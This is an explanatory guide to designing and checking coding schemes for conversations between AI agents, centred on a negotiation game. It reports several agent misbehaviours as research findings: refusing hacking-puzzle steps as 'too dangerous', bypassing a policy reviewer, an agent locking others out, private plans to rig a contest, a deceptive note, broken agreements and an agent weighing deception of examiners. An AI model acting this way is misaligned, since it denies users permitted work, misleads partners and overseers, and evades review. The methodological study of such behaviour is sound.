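# Designing and checking a behavioural coding scheme for conversations between AI agents

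## Why conversations between AI agents are coded

In behavioural coding, someone reads a record of behaviour and labels it according to written rules. Researchers have long used this method on human talk, and now also use it on conversations between AI agents. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, for instance, is a step-by-step guide to coding conversations in medical settings. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly deciding what to do next, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, with no person choosing each step. Agents mostly bargain and work together in ordinary sentences, and one experiment can produce thousands of conversations. Researchers use a coding scheme, which is the full set of labels and the rules for applying them, to turn these conversations into counts. They can then check whether, say, broken promises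 are more common in the negotiations that fail.

### Transcripts and scores

Coders read transcripts. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and any intermediate results. Such records can also contain the instructions an agent received, responses from the software around it, error codes and timestamps, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). When two agents talk, the transcript contains their messages in order and the action each agent took at the end. Some transcripts also include private reasoning, text that a model writes before it answers and that its partner never sees.

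The outcome is separate from what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Most tests of agents report only a score for the outcome, and very different conduct can earn the same score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. An agent that passes a bug-fixing test may have understood the bug or copied the repair from the project's saved history. An agent that fails a programming task may have made a small syntax error or deleted an entire branch of the code. A low score can also result from faults in the test. On a simulated airline help desk, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' results by nearly 50% on a measure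 that requires success in all five attempts.

Dubois and colleagues also found that a model did worse than they expected on a set of hacking puzzles. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To estimate how common this was, they searched all the messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals but missed others, because the models worded their refusals in many different ways. This is a large part of the case for coding, since a refusal is a kind of behaviour that a list of words describes poorly.

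A score for the outcome can miss more when several agents work together. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in simulated workplaces, compared versions of a scenario in which agents handle a report. The version with a powerful reporter finished fastest, in 35.9 minutes on average against 43 to 44 for the others, and missed the fewest deadlines. Anyone judging by speed would have preferred it, although its agents investigated least. In another of the study's workflows, the agents bypassed the only reviewer who had the relevant policy in 62.1% of episodes, which a score for the final decision does not reflect. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found a similar problem with single agents, whose success rates did not reflect how reliably they followed procedure. In 131 cases analysed by hand, 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's errors concerned the policies it was supposed to follow, while GPT-5's errors were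 of many kinds.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that checking outcomes is not enough, even with better-designed tests, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some differences between agents never affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its examiners and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it. The researchers concede that the methods for reading transcripts are imperfect. A program can check whether a reservation exists, but deciding whether an agent "gave up" or "broke its word" takes judgement, which needs rules and checks.

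### Basic terms

Suppose two agents haggle over the price of a used machine. A category is one kind of behaviour that the scheme defines, such as "concession", which could cover messages in which an agent gives up part of what it had demanded. The codebook is the written document that sets out the scheme. Its entry for "concession" might require the seller to name a price below its last one, and might exclude a discount in return for faster payment. The coder is the person or language model that assigns the labels, for example by marking "I could go down to 90" as a concession when the asking price was 100. The unit is the stretch of transcript that receives a label. If the unit is the message, one message might be labelled a concession and a dozen others not, whereas if the unit is the whole negotiation, the label applies once to all of it.

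Reliability, short for inter-rater reliability, is the extent to which coders working independently assign the same labels. For example, two coders agree completely if both mark only the offer of 90. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* lists codebook problems (unclear definitions, missing categories and overlapping categories) and too little training among the likely causes of frequent disagreement.

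Simple percentage agreement makes coders look more reliable than they are. If two coders each labelled a random tenth of the messages without reading them, they would still agree on about 82% of messages, mostly because both had left the same message blank. Kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so these two coders would score about 0.

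Validity is whether a label captures the intended behaviour. If the seller had privately settled on 90 before asking for 100, both coders would mark a concession even though the seller had conceded nothing. Reliability therefore does not guarantee validity. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of how Alaska Natives reach and keep sobriety, warns that insisting on very high reliability can even reduce validity. Coders agree most readily on surface features such as numbers and set phrases, so a researcher who keeps only those may no longer measure the behaviour that prompted the study.

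### The negotiation game

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, faced these problems and had an unusually clear record of success and failure to compare with their labels. They study grounding, the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. They built a game for two agents to observe grounding in language models, and their coding scheme is the running example below.

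The agents share a pool of three resources, with names such as wood, stone and gold. Each round begins with a fresh supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, at unit prices of 1, 1.5 and 3. Each agent has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two kinds of resource. Each also has three private projects, each with a recipe and a reward. For example, a project might need 1 stone and 5 wood and earn 9 points per run. Unspent money is worth nothing. Either agent can afford the whole supply of any one resource, so their purchases can always conflict.

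A round then runs as follows.

1. The agents take turns to send messages, up to five each. They can describe their projects, propose a division or bargain. Nothing they promise is binding. With every message an agent also writes private reasoning that its partner cannot read.
2. Each agent submits its purchase without seeing what the other has chosen. An agent may do so before its five messages are used up, and its partner then has to decide as well.
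3. If the two purchases together exceed the supply of any resource, the round is void and both agents get nothing. This is an overdraw. Otherwise each agent earns the rewards of the projects it can complete.
4. Both agents learn what the other bought, though not what the other earned.

The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own total reward, so an agent that turns down the best joint plan may have misunderstood it or may want more for itself. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated these two explanations. An overdraw is more clearly a failure because it leaves both sides with zero, but an agent can still cause one by gambling that its partner will hold back.

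Yao and colleagues varied three things in the experiment. The main one was the degree of conflict, measured as the highest reward the two agents can earn together divided by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0 both agents can have everything they want, while at 0.5 the best joint plan yields only half of that sum. They used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. They also varied whether an agent kept the same partner or met one with no memory of earlier rounds, and whether the projects stayed fixed or changed each round, which makes 12 conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in all six possible pairings, including each model against itself. Each pairing played ten games per condition, for a total of 720 games of four rounds, or 2,880 rounds.

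Newer models have superseded all three. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. Alibaba has released two newer generations of its Flash line. Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked 28th of 165 at its release in February 2026 and now ranks 106th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The failure rates below are for these three models and may not hold for their successors, but the transcripts are public and anyone can label them again.

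### Failures that the scores do not explain

The agents overdrew the pool in 15.7% of rounds, roughly 450 in all. Conflict made this more likely on average across the six pairings.

| Ratio | Rounds overdrawn | Share of best joint reward earned | Rounds that reached the best joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 24.7% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 15.3% | 78% | 55% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 6.9% | 89% | 71% |

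The bottom row is perhaps the strangest, because the pairs missed the best result in about three rounds out of ten even though neither agent had to give anything up.

Yao and colleagues took steps to rule out lack of ability, the obvious explanation. Before the games began, they had each model solve the scenarios alone, with both agents' projects in view, and kept only the scenarios that every model solved on the first attempt. Solving a scenario once shows that a model could do the arithmetic, though not that it would succeed every time.

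Exchanging messages did help the models avoid overdrafts. In a smaller set of games, the models played against copies of themselves without messages, and under strong conflict they avoided an overdraw in only 21.8% of rounds, against 69.5% with messages. Missing information accounts for part of the remaining failures. When the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects at the start, overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but the share of rounds that reached the best joint reward did not improve (52.9% without this information, 50.0% with it).

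The agents could also recover. They earned something in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw, and 81.7% of games included at least one round with the best joint reward. The choice of partner affected rewards in a way that is hard to explain from the scores. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best joint reward when paired with each other, but 63.7% and 68.2% respectively when paired with copies of themselves.

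Two overdrawn rounds show what the scores leave out. In one, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and submitted its purchase. The first agent then worked out in its private reasoning that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and bought all 10. Demand for wood came to 12, and both agents got nothing. Yao and colleagues read this as a kind of amnesia, because the agent calculated its purchase without referring to its own proposal. This reading is plausible but not certain. In the same passage of reasoning, the agent also assumed that its partner took some stone "as discussed", so it had not lost the whole conversation.

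In the other round, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take 6 stone and a little gold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed, repeated the terms and submitted a purchase that included the remaining 4 stone. Qwen then calculated that 10 stone would bring it 27 points, announced that it would take all 10, and wished its partner good luck. By then Claude could no longer change its purchase. The two agents' requests added up to 14 stone, and again both got nothing.

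These rounds are identical in the table of results, with one overdraw each and zero points for everyone. The transcripts show that one agent departed from its own proposal without saying so, while the other announced its change of plan too late for the warning to help. Other rounds may have failed because the agents never reached an agreement, or because they understood the agreement differently. Two examples cannot show how common these problems were across 2,880 rounds, so Yao and colleagues had to label the conversations to find out what happens in them before a failure.

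## Choosing what to label: messages, rounds or whole episodes

Yao and colleagues labelled whole rounds, marking each one yes or no for every category, whether it contained two messages or ten. If they had labelled single messages or whole games, they would have reported different numbers from the same transcripts. Researchers have to choose the unit before they write any definitions, because a definition of "withdrawal" that fits a whole round may not fit a single message.

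### One exchange, three sizes of unit

In a hypothetical three-round game, agent A's best project needs 6 stone and agent B's needs 4. The pool holds 10, so there is enough for both.

In round 1, A asks for 6 stone. B replies that it wants stone too, but doesn't name a number. A writes that it would rather avoid a clash and can make do with 3. B asks what A's project needs. Instead of answering, A writes that it will leave all the stone to B. A then buys only wood, which earns it much less. In round 2, A says that after last time it will stay away from stone. B offers A 6 stone. A declines on the grounds that this is safer, and buys wood again. In round 3, B repeats the offer, A accepts, and both complete their best projects.

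| Unit | When the unit counts as a withdrawal | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent lowers or drops a claim to avoid a clash | 4 of 10 messages |
| Round | The agent's purchase is a retreat from a better plan | 2 of 3 rounds |
| Whole game | A retreat happens at any point | 1 of 1 game |
| Whole game | The game ends in a retreat | 0 of 1 game |

A behaves identically in every row, but a study could report withdrawal in 40%, 67%, all or none of the units, depending on which unit it labels. Percentages from studies that use different units are therefore not comparable.

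The definition of withdrawal changes with the unit. Yao and colleagues count an agent as withdrawing when it ends up with a conservative result, for example out of fear of conflict, although a better plan was feasible. That depends on the agent's purchase, which is not part of any message. If A had sent the same messages in round 1 but then bought 6 stone, someone coding messages would still count two withdrawals in that round, while someone coding rounds would count none.

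The best unit to label depends on what the labels are for. In the negotiation game, rewards and overdraws come once per round, so labels on rounds can be matched to them directly. A researcher who wants to know which phrases make a partner back off needs labels on messages.

Messages are a popular unit partly because coders can reliably identify a change of speaker, as *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026), a study of language learners talking to a chatbot, points out. Labelling message by message also scales, and *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) does it for 13,786 agent messages. But a message such as "that works for me" means little alone, so a codebook also has to specify how much of the surrounding conversation the coder reads. In *Programming by Chat* (2026), which labels what software developers write to AI assistants, the coder sees the current message,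 the developer's previous one and the assistant's latest reply. Yao and colleagues give the coder the whole game but ask for labels only on what happens in the current round. With that much context, a coder can tell what A means by "last time" in round 2.

### Whole episodes

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows what a single label per episode can and cannot record. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched each episode for four hours, ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

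- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refuse to take part.
- **Truce:** all agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or by some other mechanism.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still open at the end.

An episode with three agents is labelled passive only if two of them refuse. If one gives up while the other two keep fighting, the episode doesn't get the label, so the results don't show that an agent gave up. Likewise, if two agents make peace while the third keeps fighting, the episode doesn't count as a truce.

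Of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, however, one agent first won by force, the lockout was then undone, and all three agents came to terms. These runs count as truces, just like runs in which the agents negotiated from the start, so the high truce rate doesn't establish that Mythos 5 agents are peaceable. Anthropic discloses how these runs were counted and marks the reversals in a separate chart of how long each run took, but the 98% figure doesn't show how many there were. An additional yes-or-no label for whether any agent was locked out at any point would have recorded the lockouts as well as the final outcome.

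The truce rule also covers episodes that readers may not think of as truces. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers gave up their own assignments. Before one such contest, the agent working in the Rust language had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The episode still fits the definition of a truce because everyone agreed to the result.

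### Single acts and sustained patterns

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live in a simulated world where they search for food, send messages and leave written notes for others to find. A language model codes a log with one line per time step, using event tags for what happens in a single step and behaviour tags for what continues over several. Some of the tags form natural pairs.

| Single act (event tag) | Sustained pattern (behaviour tag) |
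|---|---|
| Deception: one identifiable deceptive act | Deception Strategy: sustained or systematic deception |
| Conflict: one clash or hostile interaction | Aggression: sustained hostility |
| Exchange: one explicit trade | Reciprocity: repeated give and take between the same agents |

One agent, for instance, left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote privately that it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path. That note is an act of deception, but a single category for deception would not distinguish this agent from one that lied throughout its life. Separating acts from strategies still leaves a judgement to the coder, because the definitions set no minimum number of acts. One coder might label two false notes as a strategy, while another might label them as two separate events.

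The coder in *TerraLingua* has instructions to merge similar events into one entry that lists all the time steps involved. The paper reports the average number of annotations per agent, so an agent that tells ten similar lies may add no more to the average for deception than an agent that tells one.

### What coders may use as evidence

A coder who saw only the note about the south could easily take it for an honest mistake, because the intention to mislead appears only in the agent's private text. *TerraLingua* lets the coder read each agent's private memory, but every label must rest on an exact quotation from a message or a note. This makes labels easy to check, but a coder labelling a lie can quote only the false statement, not the private sentence that shows it was deliberate.

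Yao and colleagues vary the rule by category. To label a broken commitment, the coder must find the commitment in a public message, because a partner can rely only on what it has read. The agent's purchase or a later public action must then depart from that commitment. Private reasoning may serve as supporting evidence, for example by showing that the agent remembered its promise. Only public messages count for threats and appeals to fairness.

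Withdrawal is harder to label because the rule includes a motive. In the invented example, agent A explains in its messages that it fears a clash. Without those messages, a coder would need A's private reasoning to tell whether it was afraid or just had no use for stone. Even when a transcript includes that reasoning, it may not fully explain why the model acted as it did.

Some behaviour leaves no evidence in a transcript. Carletta, Isard and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of a Dialogue Structure Coding Scheme*, labelled conversations in which one person describes a route on a map and another tries to draw it. Their category for acknowledgements covers only spoken ones, because a listener who accepts an instruction just by continuing to pay attention leaves nothing to code. Similarly, an agent that sends no further message may have agreed, given up or run out of turns.

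Coders can also use results as evidence, but a label may then be tied to the result by definition. The coder in the negotiation study sees how each round ended and how much of the best joint reward the agents earned. Yao and colleagues found withdrawal in 66.4% of the rounds that avoided an overdraw but fell short of the best joint reward, compared with 11.9% of the rounds that reached it. Part of this gap follows from the rule for withdrawal, which requires that a better plan was available. To test whether withdrawal lowers rewards, researchers need a version of the category that coders can apply without seeing the result.

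### One agent or the group

Yao and colleagues apply their five core labels, including withdrawal, to rounds rather than individual agents. They found withdrawal in 940 rounds (32.6%). A round counts once even if both agents withdrew, and when two different models played each other, the label does not show which one withdrew. To compare the models on withdrawal, a reader would have to use only the games each model played against itself, which are half of the total.

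For three further tags, covering threats, appeals to fairness and voluntary disclosure of project details, the coder also records which agent was responsible. Recording the agent is more informative, but it gives coders one more thing to disagree about. Yao and colleagues call this a stricter, secondary decision and leave it out of their main agreement figures.

Other categories make sense only for a group. One agent cannot set a partition alone, because the other has to accept it and keep to it. *TerraLingua* therefore tags the two levels separately, using "Specialization" for an agent that repeatedly takes the same role and "Division of Labor" for a group whose members have stable, complementary roles. If ten agents all only gathered food, each would be a specialist, but the group would have no division of labour.

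The coding scheme also needs to define what counts as a group. In a two-player game, the group is obviously the two players. *TerraLingua* uses an algorithm to find communities from all the contacts in a run, including those between parents and offspring, so two members of the same community may never have been alive at the same time.

### Exclusive and overlapping labels

Anthropic assigns each episode exactly one of four outcomes, so the shares add up to 100%. This makes the chart clear, but an episode with both a lockout and a truce has to go under one heading. The labels in the negotiation study can overlap. Yao and colleagues assigned 3,475 core labels to 2,880 rounds, so some rounds must have more than one, and the percentages do not add up to 100.

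Smaller units can still need more than one label. *Programming by Chat* allows several labels per message because many of the developers' messages do more than one thing. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026), a study of debates between agents, treats each of its ten categories as a separate yes-or-no question about every turn. Researchers then have to check agreement for each category separately. In the study of language learners, kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across categories, which a single overall figure would not have shown.

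Carletta and colleagues kept their labels mutually exclusive by dividing the conversation into smaller units. If a speaker answers a question and then adds substantial new information, the coder splits the turn into a reply and an explanation. Each unit then needs only one label, but the coders also have to agree on where to split turns.

### When coders mark their own boundaries

Four coders divided the map conversations into small units called moves, such as questions or instructions. They agreed very well on the boundaries, with a kappa of 0.92. Most disagreements were about whether a word like "right" was its own move, or whether an answer with extra information was one move or two.

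The coders also marked longer units, which Carletta and colleagues call games. A game might begin with a question, and it lasts until the speakers achieve its purpose or abandon it. Pairs of coders agreed only 70% of the time on where games began, counting every place where any coder had marked a beginning. For games whose beginning all four coders accepted, pairs agreed 65% of the time on where the game ended.

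Coders' labels can be compared only on units that all the coders recognise. When all four coders agreed on where a game began, they also tended to agree on its type, with a kappa of 0.86. But those games came from the most orderly parts of the conversations, so the comparison left out the harder passages.

The same can happen with the invented negotiation. One coder might see a single withdrawal that lasts from A's second message to the end of round 2. Another might end the first withdrawal at A's purchase and start a new one in round 2. They would agree about what A did but report different numbers of withdrawals.

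Instructions can make such differences hard to avoid. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) has a language model divide agent logs wherever the "behavioral quality" changes, so the model must interpret the behaviour before it can decide where a unit begins. *TerraLingua* also has the coder choose the first and last step of each sustained behaviour.

Krippendorff (2014) explains in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* that comparing the number of units is not enough, because two coders can each find five units in entirely different places. Krippendorff's alternative measures how far the units overlap, and its values read like those of kappa. In a worked example with two coders and nine marked units, it is 0.515 for position alone and 0.488 when the categories count as well, so nearly all the disagreement is about where the units are. James (2026)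 describes other measures of this kind in *Counting on Consensus* and warns that they have no standard scale for what counts as good.

Kappa can mislead because its value depends on which places count as possible boundaries. If researchers count every gap between letters instead of every gap between words, they add many places where all coders agree that there is no boundary. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* argues more generally that kappas from different studies are comparable only if the studies chose their units in comparable ways.

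Fixed boundaries avoid these disagreements, but they have to suit the behaviour. Krippendorff gives the example of cutting a talk show into 30-second pieces, which can separate a question from its answer. For the largest divisions of the map conversations, Carletta and colleagues compromised by marking possible boundaries with blank lines and letting coders choose only among those.

Agent transcripts make this easier than recorded speech does, because the software already stores where each message and round begins. To study longer patterns, coders can label each round separately and have a program join neighbouring rounds with the same label. In the invented game, rounds 1 and 2 would become a single two-round withdrawal, and all coders who agreed on the round labels would get the same count.

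## Where the categories come from

Yao and colleagues chose the round as their unit, but they still had to decide what to look for in each round. Some researchers develop categories by reading transcripts, some have a language model propose them, and others start from theories about human conversation. Many studies mix these methods.

### Reading without a list

In grounded theory, a method from sociology, researchers build categories from the data. They begin with open coding, which means reading a transcript with no list of labels and writing a short name beside every passage that seems to matter. Someone reading the negotiations might write "drops stone", "plays safe" and "agrees without asking".

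The next step is constant comparison. The reader compares each new passage with earlier ones of the same name and checks whether they show the same behaviour. Suppose an agent drops its claim to stone in one round to avoid a clash, and in another because none of its projects needs stone. The reader then splits "drops stone" in two. If the cases of avoiding a clash look like those under "plays safe", the reader merges the two groups. The reader continues until saturation, when further transcripts no longer produce new categories.

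Six annotators built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025, by working through about 150 transcripts of language-model agents collaborating in teams. They arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in how the task or the agents' roles were specified, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. One mode is an agent's failure to ask for clarification, which a word search would miss because the question never appears in the transcript.

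Close reading is slow, so the samples are small and rare behaviour is easy to miss. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discuss a question over more than one round and end with a wrong answer. They then drew smaller random samples and counted how many of the taxonomy's 26 most specific labels appeared.

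| Debates sampled | Share of the 26 labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty debates were enough to find all the broader categories, but some of the fine labels are very rare. Only 14 of the 3,211 debates contain a misread tool output, for example, so a random sample of 150 would have about an even chance of containing none.

These percentages show how soon known labels reappear, but not whether the full set of debates contains behaviour that nobody named. To test for such gaps, Pitre and colleagues took 200 failed debates and had three annotators per debate describe what went wrong before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of the fine labels and 98.1% matched a broad category. That is good coverage, although the researchers did the matching themselves and may have favoured their own categories.

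### Agreement reached by revision

Three annotators independently labelled 15 transcripts using MAST's draft list of categories, over repeated rounds. Between rounds, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, until their agreement reached κ = 0.88.

This figure shows that three experts can learn to apply the definitions in nearly the same way, but a newcomer with only the codebook might not, because some of the shared understanding may exist only in the annotators' memory of their discussions. The sample also provides little evidence about rare failures. A failure mode that occurs in one transcript in twenty has a 46% chance of being absent from all 15, in which case the annotators have agreed only on its absence.

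Stopping as soon as agreement is high enough can also make a scheme look better than it is. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes an automated version of the procedure. Four language models label five transcripts per round, and the target is an average κ of at least 0.75 between pairs of models. If they miss it, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. If none of these changes helped, and a poor taxonomy had a 20% chance of reaching the target by luck in each round, it would still pass within five rounds about 67% of the time.

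Researchers can guard against this by testing the finished definitions again, on new transcripts and with coders who didn't help write them. They then report that result, even if it is worse than the result from the last round of revisions.

### Letting a model propose the names

Yao and colleagues derived their categories in two stages. First, a language model generated its own names for patterns in the negotiations, and the researchers merged names with similar meanings into candidate categories. People then reviewed the candidates and cut them down to five core labels and three auxiliary tags. The core labels are misaligned mental models (the agents understand the situation differently), broken agreements, withdrawal, partition-setting and repair.

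A model can read far more transcripts than six people can, so it is more likely to find rare behaviour. But people who review the model's list tend to focus on what is on it, so they are unlikely to add a behaviour that is missing from it unless they go back to the transcripts.

Merging names by meaning can also hide differences. When Yao and colleagues read overdrawn rounds themselves, they found apparent memory lapses, as with the agent that ignored its own proposal, and changes of plan for a higher reward, as with Qwen's late claim to all the stone. A developer would probably try to fix these in different ways, but both fall under the category of broken agreements.

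Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad headings in advance, such as reasoning, consensus and recovery from errors. A model then summarised each failed debate and gave it three to eight short tags, each with evidence from the transcript. Tags that fitted none of the headings stayed unassigned, and a program grouped similar ones as possible new categories. Without this option, the model would have had to put every tag under an existing heading, which would have hidden gaps in the list. People still edited the labels by hand to remove duplicates and make them clearer.

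A program can count some behaviours without a human coder. In the negotiation study, a program found that both agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. It also identified 339 rounds in which a pair avoided an overdraw but missed the best joint reward, and could have learned from an earlier round. In 29.2% of these, the agents repeated their previous purchases. Because the purchases are stored as numbers, anyone who runs the same program will get the same count. It therefore makes sense to check whether a program can count a behaviour before writing a category for it.

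### Borrowing from research on people

Repair is a long-established category in conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. *Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the process of detecting and responding to problems with speaking, hearing or understanding. Conversation analysts classify a repair by who signals the problem, who fixes it, and where in the sequence of turns each happens.

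In one recording, two students are designing an imaginary flat. One says "preferably square-shaped", the other asks whether this means the mirror, and the first answers that it means the room. The listener signalled the problem, and the original speaker fixed it in the next turn.

Healey and colleagues code such cases with a series of yes/no questions about whether a turn edits, amends or repeats part of what someone said. Coders sometimes have to reverse an earlier decision. For example, the question about the mirror counts as signalling a problem only because the answer treats it as a misunderstanding. If the first student had just said yes, the question might have been an ordinary request for confirmation.

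Coding four examples with the protocol takes less than an hour, including instruction, whereas the researchers needed about twelve hours to select and analyse them in the traditional way. The protocol is somewhat less accurate, however. On 76 examples from published analyses, it gave 75% of the repairs the same category as the original analyst. Healey and colleagues caution that published examples may be unusually clear, interesting or controversial, so this percentage may not hold for everyday talk.

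The sequence of problem, signal and correction carries over well to agents. If one agent writes "you take 6" and its partner asks "6 stone or 6 wood?", a coder can see from the order of the messages who noticed the problem and who solved it.

Much of the other evidence available in human talk is missing when agents exchange text. They have no puzzled faces, no pauses and no trouble hearing. They also send finished messages, so their partners rarely see them correct themselves mid-sentence. An agent may change its mind several times in its private reasoning, but its partner can't respond to that. About a third of turns in large collections of human talk contain a spoken repair, but that rate is no guide to what is normal for agents.

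Even between people, the same words can serve different purposes. "What?" can mean that someone didn't hear, or that they object. An agent that asks "you want all 10 stone?" may be checking the number or objecting to it. Yao and colleagues count something as repair only if the corrected understanding takes hold. They describe repair as the label that requires the most inference. The older protocols offer only limited help with it because they work best on visible forms.

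The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the idea of grounding in 1991. In their account, a statement becomes shared ground only when the listener has given some sign of understanding it. This gives coders a reason to look at replies. If an agent announces that it will take 6 stone and its partner changes the subject, the plan is not yet shared ground. Yao and colleagues attribute some of the agents' failures to poor grounding, because the agents kept making proposals without checking whether the other side had understood and accepted them.

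Signs of understanding may be less reliable when they come from an agent than from a person. In the negotiation game, the coding found broken agreements in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds. When an agent had no memory of earlier rounds, its partner could also refer to an arrangement that only the partner had a record of, a situation that theories of human conversation seldom need to account for.

A well-known concept doesn't always make a reliable label. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had grounded what they said, and their agreement was only κ = 0.398.

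The closest parallel to withdrawal comes from research on couples' conflicts. Psychologists describe a pattern of demand and withdrawal, in which one partner presses for a change and the other avoids the subject, falls silent or leaves the room. A coder of agent transcripts can likewise treat withdrawal as a response to something, so that an agent that doesn't mention stone is withdrawing only if stone was still in dispute.

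The motives are harder to transfer to agents. A partner who is happy with things as they are can gain from withdrawing, because nothing then has to change, but an agent that withdraws in the negotiation game usually gives up reward. It also can't leave the negotiation, since the software requires it to make a purchase. Its withdrawal may instead be a friendly message that leaves all the stone to the other side, which a coder who expects silence or irritation would miss.

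Researchers who start from theory are also likely to miss behaviour that people rarely show. For example, hardly anyone who studies couples would think to include a category for a negotiator who proposes how to divide something and, minutes later, calculates as if they had never made the proposal.

### Why failed runs are not enough

The choice of transcripts affects the list of categories as much as the method does. Yao and colleagues coded every round, whether it went well or badly, so readers can see from their results what a study of failures alone would have found.

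| Category | Rounds with the best joint reward | Rounds that fell short without an overdraw | Overdrawn rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% |
| Broken agreement | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| Withdrawal | 11.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% |
| Partition-setting | 43.9% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Repair | 29.5% | 25.7% | 0.9% |

Someone who read only the 450 or so overdrawn rounds would have seen partition-setting in about seven of them and repair in about four, and might not have made either a category. Yet partition-setting appears in nearly half of the most successful rounds. Withdrawal occurs in a third of the overdrawn rounds and in 32.6% of all rounds, so it is no more common in overdrawn rounds than overall. Without the other rounds for comparison, the same reader might have blamed it for the overdraws.

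Pitre and colleagues faced this problem with their taxonomy of failed debates. Failures of recovery, in which the group doesn't detect or repair an error, appeared in 94.9% of those debates. Without a figure for successful debates, we can't conclude from this that poor recovery makes debates fail. If 95% of successful debates also contained a failure of recovery, the label would be useless for distinguishing them from failed ones.

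The researchers therefore also coded 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. They compared the successful debates with failed ones on the same sets of questions.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

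Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. Someone who looked only at the failures would have found reasoning errors in about a third of them and could easily have listed these errors as a major cause of failure.

The large gaps lower in the table are less certain than they look because the two groups were coded with different instructions. The instructions for the failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, which may have led the coder, a language model, to find more evidence of failure. For the successful debates, the researchers wrote new instructions that hid the outcome and allowed the coder to report no errors.

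Oddly, communication errors were more common in the successes (34.6%) than in the failures (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor issues counted only under the new instructions, so they interpret only large gaps. But they don't establish how large a gap the change of instructions alone could produce.

Another part of their study suggests it could be very large. To develop a system that warns of errors before they happen, they chose 152 questions and took one successful and one failed debate on each. A language model coded all 304 debates with the same instructions, without knowing the outcomes. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus (agreeing before anyone has properly checked the answer) was much more common in failed debates (71%) than in successful ones (20%). In the matched debates, it appeared 134 times, split almost evenly between successes and failures.

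The two comparisons also used different questions and slightly different definitions, so the coding instructions may not explain the whole change. The matched comparison is still fairer, and it gives little reason to think that premature consensus by itself makes debates fail.

The label "failed recovery after disagreement" had the outcome built into its definition, as withdrawal did in the negotiation study. It originally referred to whether the group reached the correct final answer, which made it nearly impossible to apply to a successful debate. For the warning system, Pitre and colleagues redefined it as whether the agents ever resolved a visible disagreement on its merits, so that a coder could apply it without knowing the answer.

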